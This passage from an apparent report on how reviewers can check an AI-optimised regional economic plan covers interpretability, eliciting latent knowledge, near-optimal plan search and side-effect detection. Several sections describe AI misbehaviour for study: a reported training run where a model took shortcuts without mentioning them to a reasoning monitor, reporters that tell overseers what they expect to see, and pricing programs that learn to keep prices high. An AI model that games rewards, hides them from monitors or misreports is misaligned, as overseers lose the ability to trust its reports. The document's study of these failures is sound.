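An analyst can also inspect the network's intermediate numbers, which attribution does not examine and which may correspond to ideas that a person would recognise. When the region's network processes a plan, the 1,000 units in a layer produce 1,000 numbers, which define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. If plans that make life easier for parents all lie further along some direction in this space than other plans, that direction can serve as the network's version of the concept. To score a plan on this concept, an analyst multiplies each number by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the results.

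Some concepts don't fit on a straight line. The magazine Foom reports that researchers studying language models have found clouds of points shaped like circles, helixes, rolled-up sheets and trees. A network might well place the months of the year around a circle, with December next to January, and no single direction would represent that order. Eric Michaud of MIT told the magazine that there was "a lot of confusion" in the field but also a lot of progress.

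A network can represent more concepts than a layer has units, by letting their directions overlap. One unit then responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to pull the concepts apart. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each point as a sum of a few *features* from a long list, perhaps 20,000 for a layer of 1,000 units. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features,

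where λ sets how strongly the training favours short descriptions. *Circuit tracing* then follows which features in one layer strengthen or weaken features in the next, and produces a diagram of the route from input to output. Both methods describe a simplified copy of the network, so researchers have to confirm what they find by changing the features in the original and watching the output.

That confirmation can fail. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to rank a sparse autoencoder's features by importance and found that the rankings disagreed with the measured effects of changing those features. SHAP was fairly good at finding features that responded when the researchers inserted emotional wording into a text, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted such wording, it scored 0.52 or less,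 probably because the deletion shifted many features by amounts too small to notice. A reviewer who switches off features one at a time and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't use the factor being tested.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn something new from a network's internal numbers comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal numbers for concepts that human players lacked, then tried to teach those concepts to people. The study appeared in PNAS in 2025.

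The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. This selected ideas that the system had learned late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred in each position with several it rejected. They looked for a direction in one layer's space along which the preferred continuation scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, or at least as low if the plan was meant to avoid something. They also favoured directions with few non-zero entries, to exclude irrelevant information.

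The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. A direction for the presence of a particular piece sorted new positions correctly 99% of the time, and directions for strategic themes about 92%. Shifting AlphaZero's internal numbers along a strategic direction also made it better at puzzles on that theme, so the network was using the concept, not just storing it.

Most of the new directions were useless, or applied to a single position. To filter them, the researchers tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions showing the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to measure how much training helped when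 the positions weren't chosen to show the concept. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. For those that passed, the student learned as much from 50 rounds of training on a few examples as from 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play.

The next filter was for novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top human games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. Novelty here is therefore a matter of degree, measured using AlphaZero's own network.

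Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They each tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

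| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one by only a single puzzle. The puzzles before and after were different and may not have been equally hard, and the study reports no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. Some of the gain could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. But the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

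In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop, then retreated it on the next move. The attack provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster had made the natural move, playing the bishop straight to its final square. That player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. A lesson on another concept, valuing space above captured pieces, did not work. A grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson and the wrong one in a puzzle after it.

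### Why an economy is harder than chess

The rules of chess are exact and complete, so every position AlphaZero reaches when it calculates ahead could occur in a real game. The region's network instead relies on relationships it has estimated from records, and its errors grow as the plan moves away from past settings.

Chess also has the right objective built in, because only winning counts. In the region's plan, a sacrifice made to improve the overall score could cause patients to miss appointments. Anyone who doubts AlphaZero can play against it a thousand times, but the region can try its plan only once and must wait five years for the result.

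The teachability test shows that one network can learn a concept from another, but it can learn a mistake just as well. Suppose the region's network has learned that higher ferry fares always raise revenue, because no fare in the records was high enough to drive passengers away. A student network would learn this easily, and so would officials. In chess, the teacher's results had already shown that its ideas were good.

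The grandmasters were also exceptional students, with decades of practice at learning ideas from a few positions. Few economists have seen thousands of regional plans along with their outcomes. Still, the region could use the same testing method. Analysts could find a direction that separates the recommended plan from close runners-up, choose smaller problems in which that direction matters, and show officials the system's choices on half of them. If the officials then predict its choices on the other half better than before, they have learned how the system chooses, though they would still need outside evidence on whether it chooses well.

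### Asking a system what it knows

Asking the network what will happen to patients would be much easier, but the answer might be false even if the network contains the right information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions that lead to predictions people like. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so the picture looks fine whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, since it has to predict the pictures, but the pictures don't reveal it.

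The region's official statistics act as its sensors. Suppose patients in remote villages stop booking appointments because they can't get to them. They can't miss appointments they haven't booked, so the figure for missed appointments falls and the dashboard shows an improvement. To predict this fall, the network may well have had to represent the fact that patients were giving up.

To get this information, engineers could train a *reporter*, an extra network that reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions in ordinary language. They would train it on cases where officials know the answer. Two very different reporters would answer those cases correctly. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's numbers represent, while a *human simulator* reports what an official looking at the dashboard would believe. Their answers match when officials are right but differ when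 officials are wrong, which is when the region needs the reporter's help.

Training may even favour the human simulator over the translator. If officials made mistakes in 20 of 1,000 training answers, a perfect human simulator would match all 1,000, while a perfect translator would match only 980.

The Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* lists proposals along with *counterexamples*, ways a bad reporter could still pass. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal numbers, because an official who can't tell what happened would tend to give the same answer every time. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses those internal numbers as a source of randomness. It picks one of the situations that would fit the dashboard and describes it confidently, so its answers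 vary as much as a translator's but are no more truthful than before.

No general solution appears to have followed. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, but a region could accept a weaker guarantee. It could collect past cases in which officials believed the dashboard and a later audit proved them wrong, keep these out of the reporter's training, and then test the reporter on them. The reporter fails if it repeats the officials' mistakes and passes if it gives the auditors' answers. This test is useful, though a reporter that passes may only be simulating better-informed humans.

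### When the system writes down its reasons

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reviewer can read it without training a reporter. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes using one language model to read the written reasoning, or chain of thought, of a stronger model as it worked on programming tasks. The aim was to catch *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective for this than watching only the model's actions and output.

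Penalising the model whenever its reasoning mentions a trick can lead it to use tricks without mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

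*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs rose in proportion to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the wording would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

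This was one small run, and the model was not part of any product. But in a comparable run at Google where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Even at the end, the penalised model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so reading the reasoning remained worthwhile.

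A reviewer who receives written reasons with a plan should therefore ask how the developers trained the system, including whether they ever rewarded it for giving reasons that sounded acceptable. The reviewer should also ask which system wrote the reasons. If a network without language produced the plan and a language model explained it afterwards, the explanation is an interpretation from outside the network and doesn't record how the network produced the plan.

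### Trying the methods on the region's plan

Suppose the region's network also predicts missed appointments, counting patients who have given up booking. It predicts 6,000 more a year under the plan than under today's settings. To find out why, an analyst makes the 100 changes one at a time in a random order and notes when the prediction jumps. Repeating this for 100 random orders takes about 10,000 runs, which a network of this size can do in seconds. On average, the bus, clinic and parking changes are each credited with about 2,000 of the extra missed appointments, give or take 300, and the other 97 changes with none. Running the eight combinations of those three changes then shows that undoing any one of them prevents the increase.

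This search is more dependable than the random plans behind the Sobol indices, which can easily miss a harm that needs many changes at once. Each of these orders ends at the full plan, so none can miss it. Its weakness is that the partial plans along the way may be unlike anything in the records. Repeating the search with 25 retrained networks would show which credits are stable.

A reviewer might learn what the plan's many small changes have in common by examining the network's internal numbers. Suppose the direction in those numbers that separates the plan from its runners-up also scores highly for evening classes, early buses and longer nursery hours. An analyst might label it "parents' free time", then shift the numbers along it to see whether predicted income rises. If it does, the council has a one-line account of the plan, which it can investigate by asking parents in a survey whether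 lack of time keeps them from working.

The reviewer can also ask the system, "Who will be worse off?" If it answers that patients in two villages will stop booking, the reviewer can test this by calling their clinics. The reviewer learns very little from the answer "nobody", because a truthful reporter and a human simulator reading a reassuring dashboard could both have given it.

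## Searching for side effects nobody reported

If the system reports that nobody will be worse off, the reviewer has to check independently for people who will be. Asking each department what its own changes will do may not reveal them, because many changes that are each too small to mention can add up to a large harm.

### Three minutes at a time

Suppose a cautious plan moves each of the region's 100 levers by 0.05, where 1 is the distance from today's setting to the end of the range. The score doesn't include the time residents spend waiting in queues, at bus stops and on the phone to the council. Moving any one lever all the way would raise or lower the average household's waiting time by an hour a week, so moving it by 0.05 changes waiting time by three minutes a week.

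If the ups and downs follow no pattern, their effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically √100 × 0.05 = 0.5, or half an hour a week. If they all add to the waiting, the total is 100 × 0.05 = 5 hours a week. That is 260 hours a year for every household, although no single change added more than three minutes a week. This can happen even if the levers don't interact. The plan wouldn't look unusual, since it lies √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5 units from today's settings, while a typical past plan lies one unit away.

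Most cases fall somewhere in between. If 60 changes add to the waiting and 40 reduce it, the total is 20 × 0.05 = 1 hour. In general,

extra waiting = 5 hours × correlation,

where the correlation compares the levers' effects on waiting with their effects on income. It is 1 if every change that raises income also adds to the waiting, and −1 if every such change reduces it. Unrelated effects still have a chance correlation of about 0.1 in one direction or the other, which gives the half hour above. The optimiser moves each lever in whichever direction raises income, so this correlation determines what happens to waiting. It can be negative, since a shorter form saves time for clerks and residents alike.

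The correlation is high when the extra income comes from taking up more of residents' time. A council that closes its counters two hours earlier needs fewer staff, so it can lower taxes, but people queue for longer. Each lever's effect on income then combines a genuine gain or loss with a saving made by taking up residents' time. In the table, these savings are all the same size, and the genuine effects follow a bell curve centred on zero.

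| Typical size of genuine effects | Levers that add to the waiting | Extra waiting per week |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the shifted costs | 84 of 100 | 3.4 hours |
| Twice the shifted costs | 69 of 100 | 1.9 hours |
| Ten times the shifted costs | 54 of 100 | 0.4 hours |

Even when genuine effects are twice as large as the shifted costs, the side effect is almost four times what unrelated effects would typically produce. The theory of incomplete objectives centres on the same conflict, because the counted and uncounted things there also draw on shared resources.

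If the world model tracks waiting time, a single run of the whole plan shows the total. If it doesn't, the reviewer can still check without measuring any queues, by asking someone from each service whether each change will make residents wait longer and counting the answers. If waiting time had no link to income, about 50 of the 100 changes would add to it, with a standard deviation of five. A count of 69 would be nearly four standard deviations above that.

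### Why harmful plans rise to the top

The same thing happens when a system chooses among whole plans. In *An unethical optimization principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) studied software that looks for a company's most profitable strategy, such as a way of setting insurance prices. They call a strategy unethical if customers, regulators or others might punish the company for it once they understood it. In 2018, for example, a British newspaper reported that several motor insurers quoted noticeably higher prices for a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than for an otherwise identical one called John Smith.

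Their principle is that software seeking the highest return is "disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy" unless its objective allows enough for the punishment. For each strategy,

true return = apparent return − later penalty + prediction error.

The software ranks strategies by their apparent return, which is the return before subtracting any penalties for unethical conduct. The main assumption is that unethical strategies earn the same on average as ethical ones after the penalties are subtracted. Their apparent returns are therefore higher on average, by the size of the average penalty. Under mild conditions these returns also vary more, because the penalties vary.

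Beale and colleagues measure the effect with an odds ratio, written Υ:

Υ = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [η ÷ (1 − η)],

where η is the share of all strategies that are unethical and p is the chance that the software picks one of them. If Υ is 10 and 5% of strategies are unethical, p is about 35%. If only 1% are unethical, p is about 9%.

The size of Υ depends on how quickly high returns become rare. Suppose 1% of the plans in a region are harmful. The scores of harmful and harmless plans each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but harmful plans score half a point more on average. About one harmless plan in 741 scores above 3, compared with one harmful plan in 161, so a harmful plan is 4.6 times as likely to score that high. It is 12 times as likely to score above 5. The chance that the top-scoring plan is harmful is about 4% in a random sample of 1,000 plans, 9% in a million and 16%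 in a billion. Beale and colleagues prove that with bell-curve returns this chance approaches certainty as the search grows without limit, though in this example it rises slowly.

The result changes if the returns are *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few strategies do far better than nearly all others. An advantage of half a point hardly matters when the best returns are hundreds of points ahead. If the frequency of returns above a level x falls in proportion to 1 ÷ x^ν, Υ approaches (1 + γ)^ν, where γ is the extra spread among unethical strategies. With ν = 7, an extra spread of 5% gives an odds ratio of about 1.4, and 50% gives about 17.

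This model, which its creators call deliberately oversimplified, treats the strategies as independent random draws. An optimiser doesn't search like that, and neighbouring plans tend to have similar scores. The definition of harm is also narrow. Patients in a remote village can't fine or boycott a government, so a plan that hurts only them might carry no penalty and count as ethical. A region can fix this by replacing the penalty in the formula with the value of the harm, and the mathematics stays the same.

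Ideally someone would remove the harmful strategies before the search begins, but EPFL's *Ethics and AI* points out that this may be impossible, because people can't specify them in advance. Beale and colleagues advise inspecting the strategies at the top of the ranking, where harmful ones should be most common. The result also gives a rough estimate of how common they are overall:

η = p ÷ [(1 − p) × Υ + p],

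where p is now the harmful share of the inspected strategies. If ten of the top 50 plans turn out to be harmful and Υ is 10, then η is 0.2 ÷ 8.2, or about 2.4%. A reviewer who inspected 50 random plans instead would expect to find only one harmful plan. Beale and colleagues warn against putting much faith in the precision of such estimates, and the main benefit is probably that the ten plans show reviewers what kind of harm to look for.

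### Plans that are almost as good

The 50 highest-scoring plans could all be versions of one plan, with a fare a cent higher or a clinic closing a minute earlier. A reviewer can learn more from plans that score nearly as well but differ as much as possible. The *near-optimal set* contains every plan that respects the constraints and scores within a chosen margin of the best. For a linear program that minimises cost, Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, define it as all plans x for which

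Ax ≤ b and cᵀx ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest cost.

Here Ax ≤ b stands for the original constraints, cᵀx is the cost of the plan and ε is the margin, for example 0.05.

The choice between training and roads is small enough to work out by hand. The best plan spent €3m on training and €1m on roads, and added €11m a year. With a margin of 10%, any allowed plan that adds at least €9.9m a year counts as near-optimal. These plans fill a triangle with corners at (3, 1), (3, 0.45) and (1.9, 2.1), where the first number is spending on training and the second is spending on roads, in millions of euros. Spending on roads can therefore be anything from €0.45m to €2.1m. The bus route to the hospital stays open only if the region spends no more than €0.5m on roads, and some of these plans meet that limit. With a margin of 5%, the lowest spending on roads is €0.725m, so every near-optimal plan closes the route.

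For the full plan, the margin should be a percentage of the gain, not of total income. A plan within 5% of the €31,200 best average income could leave households with an average of €29,640, less than they have today. A margin of 5% of the €1,200 gain allows only plans with a predicted average income of at least €31,140.

To find out whether a harm is avoidable, an analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Find the best plan and record its gain.
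2. Add a constraint that the gain must be at least 95% of that.
3. Replace the objective with an outcome of interest, such as missed appointments, and search for the plan with the fewest.
4. Search again for the plan with the most.

Each outcome takes two more searches. The region might get these results:

| Outcome | Recommended plan | Lowest found | Highest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra missed appointments a year | 6,000 | 0 | 7,500 |
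| Ferry crossings a day | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Increase in monthly rent | €45 | €41 | €47 |

The region can avoid the missed appointments for at most €60 per household, which is 5% of the gain. It can also keep the ferry for that price, though possibly not with the same plan. But every plan found within the margin raises rents by more than €40, so the council must either accept higher rents or give up more of the gain. A shadow price on rents would describe only the effect of a slight change, whereas these searches show how far rents can move within the margin.

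Because of interactions in the world model, a plan with no extra missed appointments is a more reliable result than the €41 rise. Anyone can run the plan and check it, which settles the question as far as the model goes. But €41 may only be the lowest rise the optimiser found, unless it can prove that no lower one is possible.

### Mapping the whole set

The separate ranges also don't show which outcomes can occur together. Perhaps one near-optimal plan avoids the missed appointments and another keeps the ferry, but none does both. To see which combinations are possible, analysts try to map the whole near-optimal set. The field is called *modelling to generate alternatives*. Its early work, in the 1970s and 1980s, was on public-sector planning and land use, but most of its recent users plan energy systems.

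Analysts can't map the whole set of plans in 100 dimensions, so they map a few *properties* of each plan, such as the number of missed appointments or the total capacity of a region's wind turbines. Several simple methods do this, and they differ mainly in how they choose the next plan. One minimises and maximises each property in turn. Another gives the properties random weights and optimises their weighted sum. A third, "hop-skip-jump", steers the next plan away from whatever earlier plans used. These methods are called *heuristic* because they follow sensible rules without a guarantee. The analyst chooses how many rounds to run, and the results don't show how much of the set was missed.

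*Modelling All Alternatives*, or MAA, draws the smallest outline that encloses all the plans found so far, then searches outwards from each face of it. It stops when the enclosed volume has almost stopped growing. In a linear program, any blend of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal, so every plan inside the outline is too. But a slow increase in volume doesn't prove that little remains outside, and the work of computing the outline grows so quickly with the number of properties that MAA can handle about ten at most. Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, put the practical limit nearer eight.

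Their own method also keeps a second outline. The inner one encloses the plans found so far, and the outer one encloses everything the program has not yet ruled out, so the true set lies between them. In each round, the program takes the point in the outer outline farthest from the inner one, finds the near-optimal plan closest to that point, and adds the plan to the inner outline. If the point itself was not near-optimal, the program also cuts it off the outer outline. The largest remaining gap between the outlines is a guaranteed limit on the error, in whatever units the properties use.

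Turan and colleagues tested this on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, with six properties such as the capacity of solar panels and gas plants. ORACLE narrowed the gap to one gigawatt in 30 rounds and to 0.1 gigawatts in 144. None of the five heuristic methods got below one gigawatt in 200 rounds. Three of them had enclosed nearly as much volume as ORACLE, so the remaining gap was partly due to difficulty proving what they had covered. But the heuristic methods had also missed whole types of design. ORACLE found a near-optimal design with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas, while the closest design from one heuristic method had a lot of wind and no solar. Someone relying on that method could have concluded that the moderate mix was too expensive.

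ORACLE's search for the farthest point takes longer with every round. Hajikazemi and Steinke proved that this point is always at a corner of the outer outline, so a computer can list the corners and measure the distance from each one. They tested their version, G-ORACLE, on a model of Europe's electricity system with 2.7 million variables, eight properties and a margin of 5%. G-ORACLE took 247 rounds to map the set to within 4% of each property's range, and each search took no more than seven seconds. The same step in ORACLE took over eight hours by round 94, when the gap was still almost 8%.

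| Method | Where it looks next | When it stops | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic methods | Preset or random directions | After a chosen number of rounds | No measure of what they missed |
| MAA | Outwards from each face of the outline | When the volume nearly stops growing | About ten properties at most, no limit on the error |
| ORACLE | At the largest gap between two outlines | When the gap is small enough | Finding the gap becomes very slow |
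| G-ORACLE | At the largest gap, by checking corners | When the gap is small enough | The number of corners may explode with more properties |

Each G-ORACLE round also needs two full solutions of the energy model, which together typically took six and a half minutes. The whole map therefore took about 27 hours, a short time for a five-year plan. The main problem for the region would be that ORACLE and G-ORACLE rely on blends of acceptable plans also being acceptable. That may not be true in an economy where childcare makes training more valuable. A blend of two good plans might then fall outside the margin, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

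### How different near-equal plans can be

In the European model, plans within 5% of the lowest cost had between 236 and 535 gigawatts of onshore wind and between 184 and 1,290 gigawatts of fixed solar panels. Hydrogen storage ranged from none to 164 terawatt-hours. Some of the variation in fixed panels arises because panels that follow the sun were counted separately and can replace them, but the ranges are still very wide for a 5% difference in cost.

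Other studies found much the same. Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025), in *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, modelled making hydrogen in Morocco and sending it to Belgium, either directly or as ammonia, methane or methanol. Solar panels, wind turbines and storage could each be left out while keeping the cost within 10% of the lowest. Solar power with storage and methanol worked well if wind power was limited, and wind power with ammonia or methane worked well if storage was scarce. The method produced about a million designs, which Kchaou and colleagues summarised with decision trees. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) reports that individual regions also have extensive freedom within near-optimal designs for Europe in 2050.

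If economic plans are anything like this, the region has a lot of room to avoid side effects at little cost, but very small differences in score can also decide which plan the optimiser recommends. The recommended plan might cause 6,000 missed appointments and beat a harmless alternative by only €2 per household, a difference far smaller than the errors in the world model. Adding missed appointments as a second objective would help, but wouldn't replace the wider search. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) cites a study of vehicle mixes chosen by both cost and carbon emissions. In that study, plans up to 0.5% worse than the best combinations were more varied than the best combinations themselves.

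Trutnevyte also compared a real energy system with the cheapest one, using a model of Britain's electricity supply from 1990 to 2014 with historical costs and demand wherever records existed. The system Britain built cost between 9% and 23% more than the model's cheapest one, depending on the assumptions. Many companies and governments made the real decisions, and they cared about things besides cost.

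That figure doesn't measure how much extra people were willing to pay for other benefits. The model had perfect foresight, so it was given the fuel prices of 2010 when it chose power stations for 1990, which nobody in Britain knew at the time. Records of operating costs were also scarce, and Trutnevyte had to borrow values from later studies. When stakeholders in Switzerland were asked more directly in interviews, various of them said they would accept costs 30% higher to reach goals such as energy independence, though people may accept less when they actually have to pay.

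The British case is a reason for the reviewer to look beyond the recommended plan. Officials will change parts of it during five years of negotiation and delay, so the region may end up with a plan that scores 10% or 20% below the best. If most plans within 20% of the best score keep the buses running, the missed appointments are peculiar to the recommended plan. If nearly all of them cut rural transport, small amendments probably won't prevent the harm.

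### Outcomes nobody has named

All these methods require the reviewer to choose which outcomes to maximise or minimise. They can find the plan with the fewest missed appointments only if somebody suggests missed appointments as an outcome to check and the world model predicts them. A harm that nobody has listed can be present in every near-optimal plan without affecting the results.

A reviewer can record every outcome that the model can compute, under thousands of different assumptions, and look for anything strange. This takes little effort and may well catch something, but it will also raise false alarms. With 500 outcomes and a 1% false alarm rate for each, the reviewer would expect five warnings from a harmless plan. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues argue in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) that nobody can explore all the uncertainty in a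 large system. With 250 independent uncertain quantities, the chance that at least one falls more than three standard deviations from its expected value is about one in two. The quantities that matter most may not be in the model at all, and hundreds of simulations can give the false impression that someone has checked everything.

Elder and colleagues recommend using a model to find explanations that people can test in the real world. In the waiting example, learning that the plan saves staff time by using up residents' time is more useful than learning that waiting rises by five hours. A reviewer who knows this can ask where else it might happen, and so find outcomes that were missing from the list. For example, parents may have to fill in the forms that school secretaries used to complete, which nobody had thought of as waiting.

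Another response is to ask people what they care about before the search and let their answers steer it. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, did this for the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, a German campus with about 44,000 students and staff. They interviewed 16 people, including students, building managers and members of a climate group. They derived 11 measurable attributes from the interviews, including investment costs, space taken up on campus and the number of lorry deliveries a year, an attribute that a modeller who thought only about cost and carbon might never have included.

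For each attribute that could steer the search, Bergup and colleagues identified the technologies that contribute most to it and those that help avoid it. They then had the optimiser use as much or as little of each group as possible while keeping costs within the margin. This produced 691 alternatives, which they ranked by the priorities of 11 stakeholders.

The method can use an attribute to guide its search only if each decision variable contributes to it separately. The region's waiting time qualifies because each lever adds or removes its own three minutes, but missed appointments don't, because the harm comes from buses, clinics and parking together. Attributes of that kind still count when the stakeholders rank the finished alternatives, but by then the search may have produced no plan that avoids the harm. The list also depends on who is interviewed. Bergup and colleagues asked interviewees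 to suggest others, which is a good way to find a receptionist but may not reach a patient who has given up on the clinic.

### A second system that looks for harm

The region could also build a second system and reward it for finding harm, by searching for the group of residents that loses most from the recommended plan. It could describe each resident by ten characteristics, such as age, village and access to a car, with three possible values for each. A group can fix each characteristic at one of its values or ignore it, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, groups. A computer can check all of them, which no official would do, and it might find that people over 70 without a car in two villages lose access to a doctor.

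The optimiser's curse applies to this search as well. If the plan hurt nobody and each group's estimated loss contained only random error, the largest of a million independent estimates would still be almost five standard errors above zero. The groups overlap, so the real figure would be somewhat lower, but the second system would always find an alarming result. The reviewer should therefore test its findings on fresh data, as with the promised gain, or phone the two villages.

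The reward for the system that searches for side effects needs as much thought as the objective of the system that made the plan. If the searching system earns a point for every harm it reports, it will send the reviewer too many trivial ones, and if it is penalised heavily for false alarms, it will report too little. It could instead earn points in proportion to how much harm an independent check confirms. The two systems should also be separate, since a model may be poor at criticising its own work, as the one in the SocioHack experiments was.

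To learn what silence from this system is worth, analysts can plant known harms in test plans and count how many it finds. Suppose it finds 15 out of 20. If the reviewer had put the chance of a serious hidden harm at 30%, a search that finds nothing brings it down to

(0.3 × 0.25) ÷ (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7) = 9.7%.

This calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that real harms are as easy to find as the planted ones. Real harms may be harder to find, because the analysts could plant only harms they had thought of. If both systems use the same world model, they also share its gaps. For example, if patients stop booking appointments and the model records only missed appointments, the second system will also count the drop in missed appointments as an improvement.

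A language model could help with some of those gaps by suggesting outcomes that the world model doesn't contain. It could read the 100 changes and describe how each might alter someone's week, for example by making them leave home earlier, pay for something that used to be free, or stop going somewhere altogether. Many of these stories will be wrong, and the language model may leave out the one that matters. But if a story describes a patient who no longer books appointments, the reviewer can compare the clinic's register with its bookings, a check that no search over the existing outcomes would have suggested.

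## Trying the plan in stages

Every check so far takes place while the plan exists only in a model. Some effects appear later, because people, companies and other computer systems respond to the plan. To find them, a government has to put part of the plan into force, watch what happens and be ready to stop.

### How people respond to policies and forecasts

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a pattern in past data may stop holding when a government tries to use it, because people's behaviour depended on the old policy. This warning is known as the *Lucas critique*. Suppose the region has twice cut its building fee for a single year, and builders started 300 more homes than usual each time. Builders had brought 200 of those 300 forward from later years to catch the low fee. A permanent cut gives them no reason to hurry, so it adds only 100 homes a year. A world model that learns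 from those two years wrongly predicts 300.

Economists usually respond by modelling what people want and what limits them, since these should change less than habits do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the central bankers' symposium at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that the critique applies in two ways when AI agents make the decisions. The agents adapt to an announced policy faster than people do. Economists also can't model the agents' aims in the usual way, because those aims are encoded somewhere in a network's weights, and the agents' behaviour can change with a new prompt or retraining.

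A forecast can also change what it predicts, which computer scientists call *performative prediction*. Suppose rents in a town would rise by €20 a month without a published forecast, but landlords who see a forecast add half of it to their increase. If the region forecasts €20, rents rise by €30. If it forecasts €30, they rise by €35. Only a forecast of €40 comes true, and tenants then pay €20 a month more than they would have without it. An analyst who checked only the forecast's accuracy would find nothing wrong. If landlords added the whole forecast instead of half, every forecast would be €20 too low.

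Two booksellers on Amazon got into a loop of that kind in 2011, as Chiodo and Müller (2025) recount in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*. One seller's program set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other's set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because that seller had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's after making a sale. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by 1.266 every day, until a copy of *The Making of a Fly* cost $23,698,655.93. At that rate, a $100 book would reach this price in less than eight weeks.

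### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The book's price was obviously absurd, but pricing programs that learn from experience can raise prices by amounts that look normal. This could affect the region directly. If nurseries' software raises fees whenever the childcare subsidy goes up, part of the subsidy will not benefit parents.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms selling similar products. Each firm's program chose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. At the competitive level, neither firm can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. A program remembered just the last two prices, its own and its rival's, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each price in each situation it kept an estimate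 of long-run profit, 3,375 estimates in all, and after every round it updated one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually came to choose the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the outcome as

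profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

With two firms whose programs gave future profit a lot of weight, the average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning speed and amount of experimentation that the researchers tried. The programs had learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Punishment deters a program only if it gives weight to future profit, and when the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%. At the higher δ, the gain with three or four firms was smaller than with two but still substantial.

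Learning took an average of about 850,000 rounds at a middle setting. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed it every minute would need about 19 months. Prices started to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues leave open how quickly this could happen in a real market.

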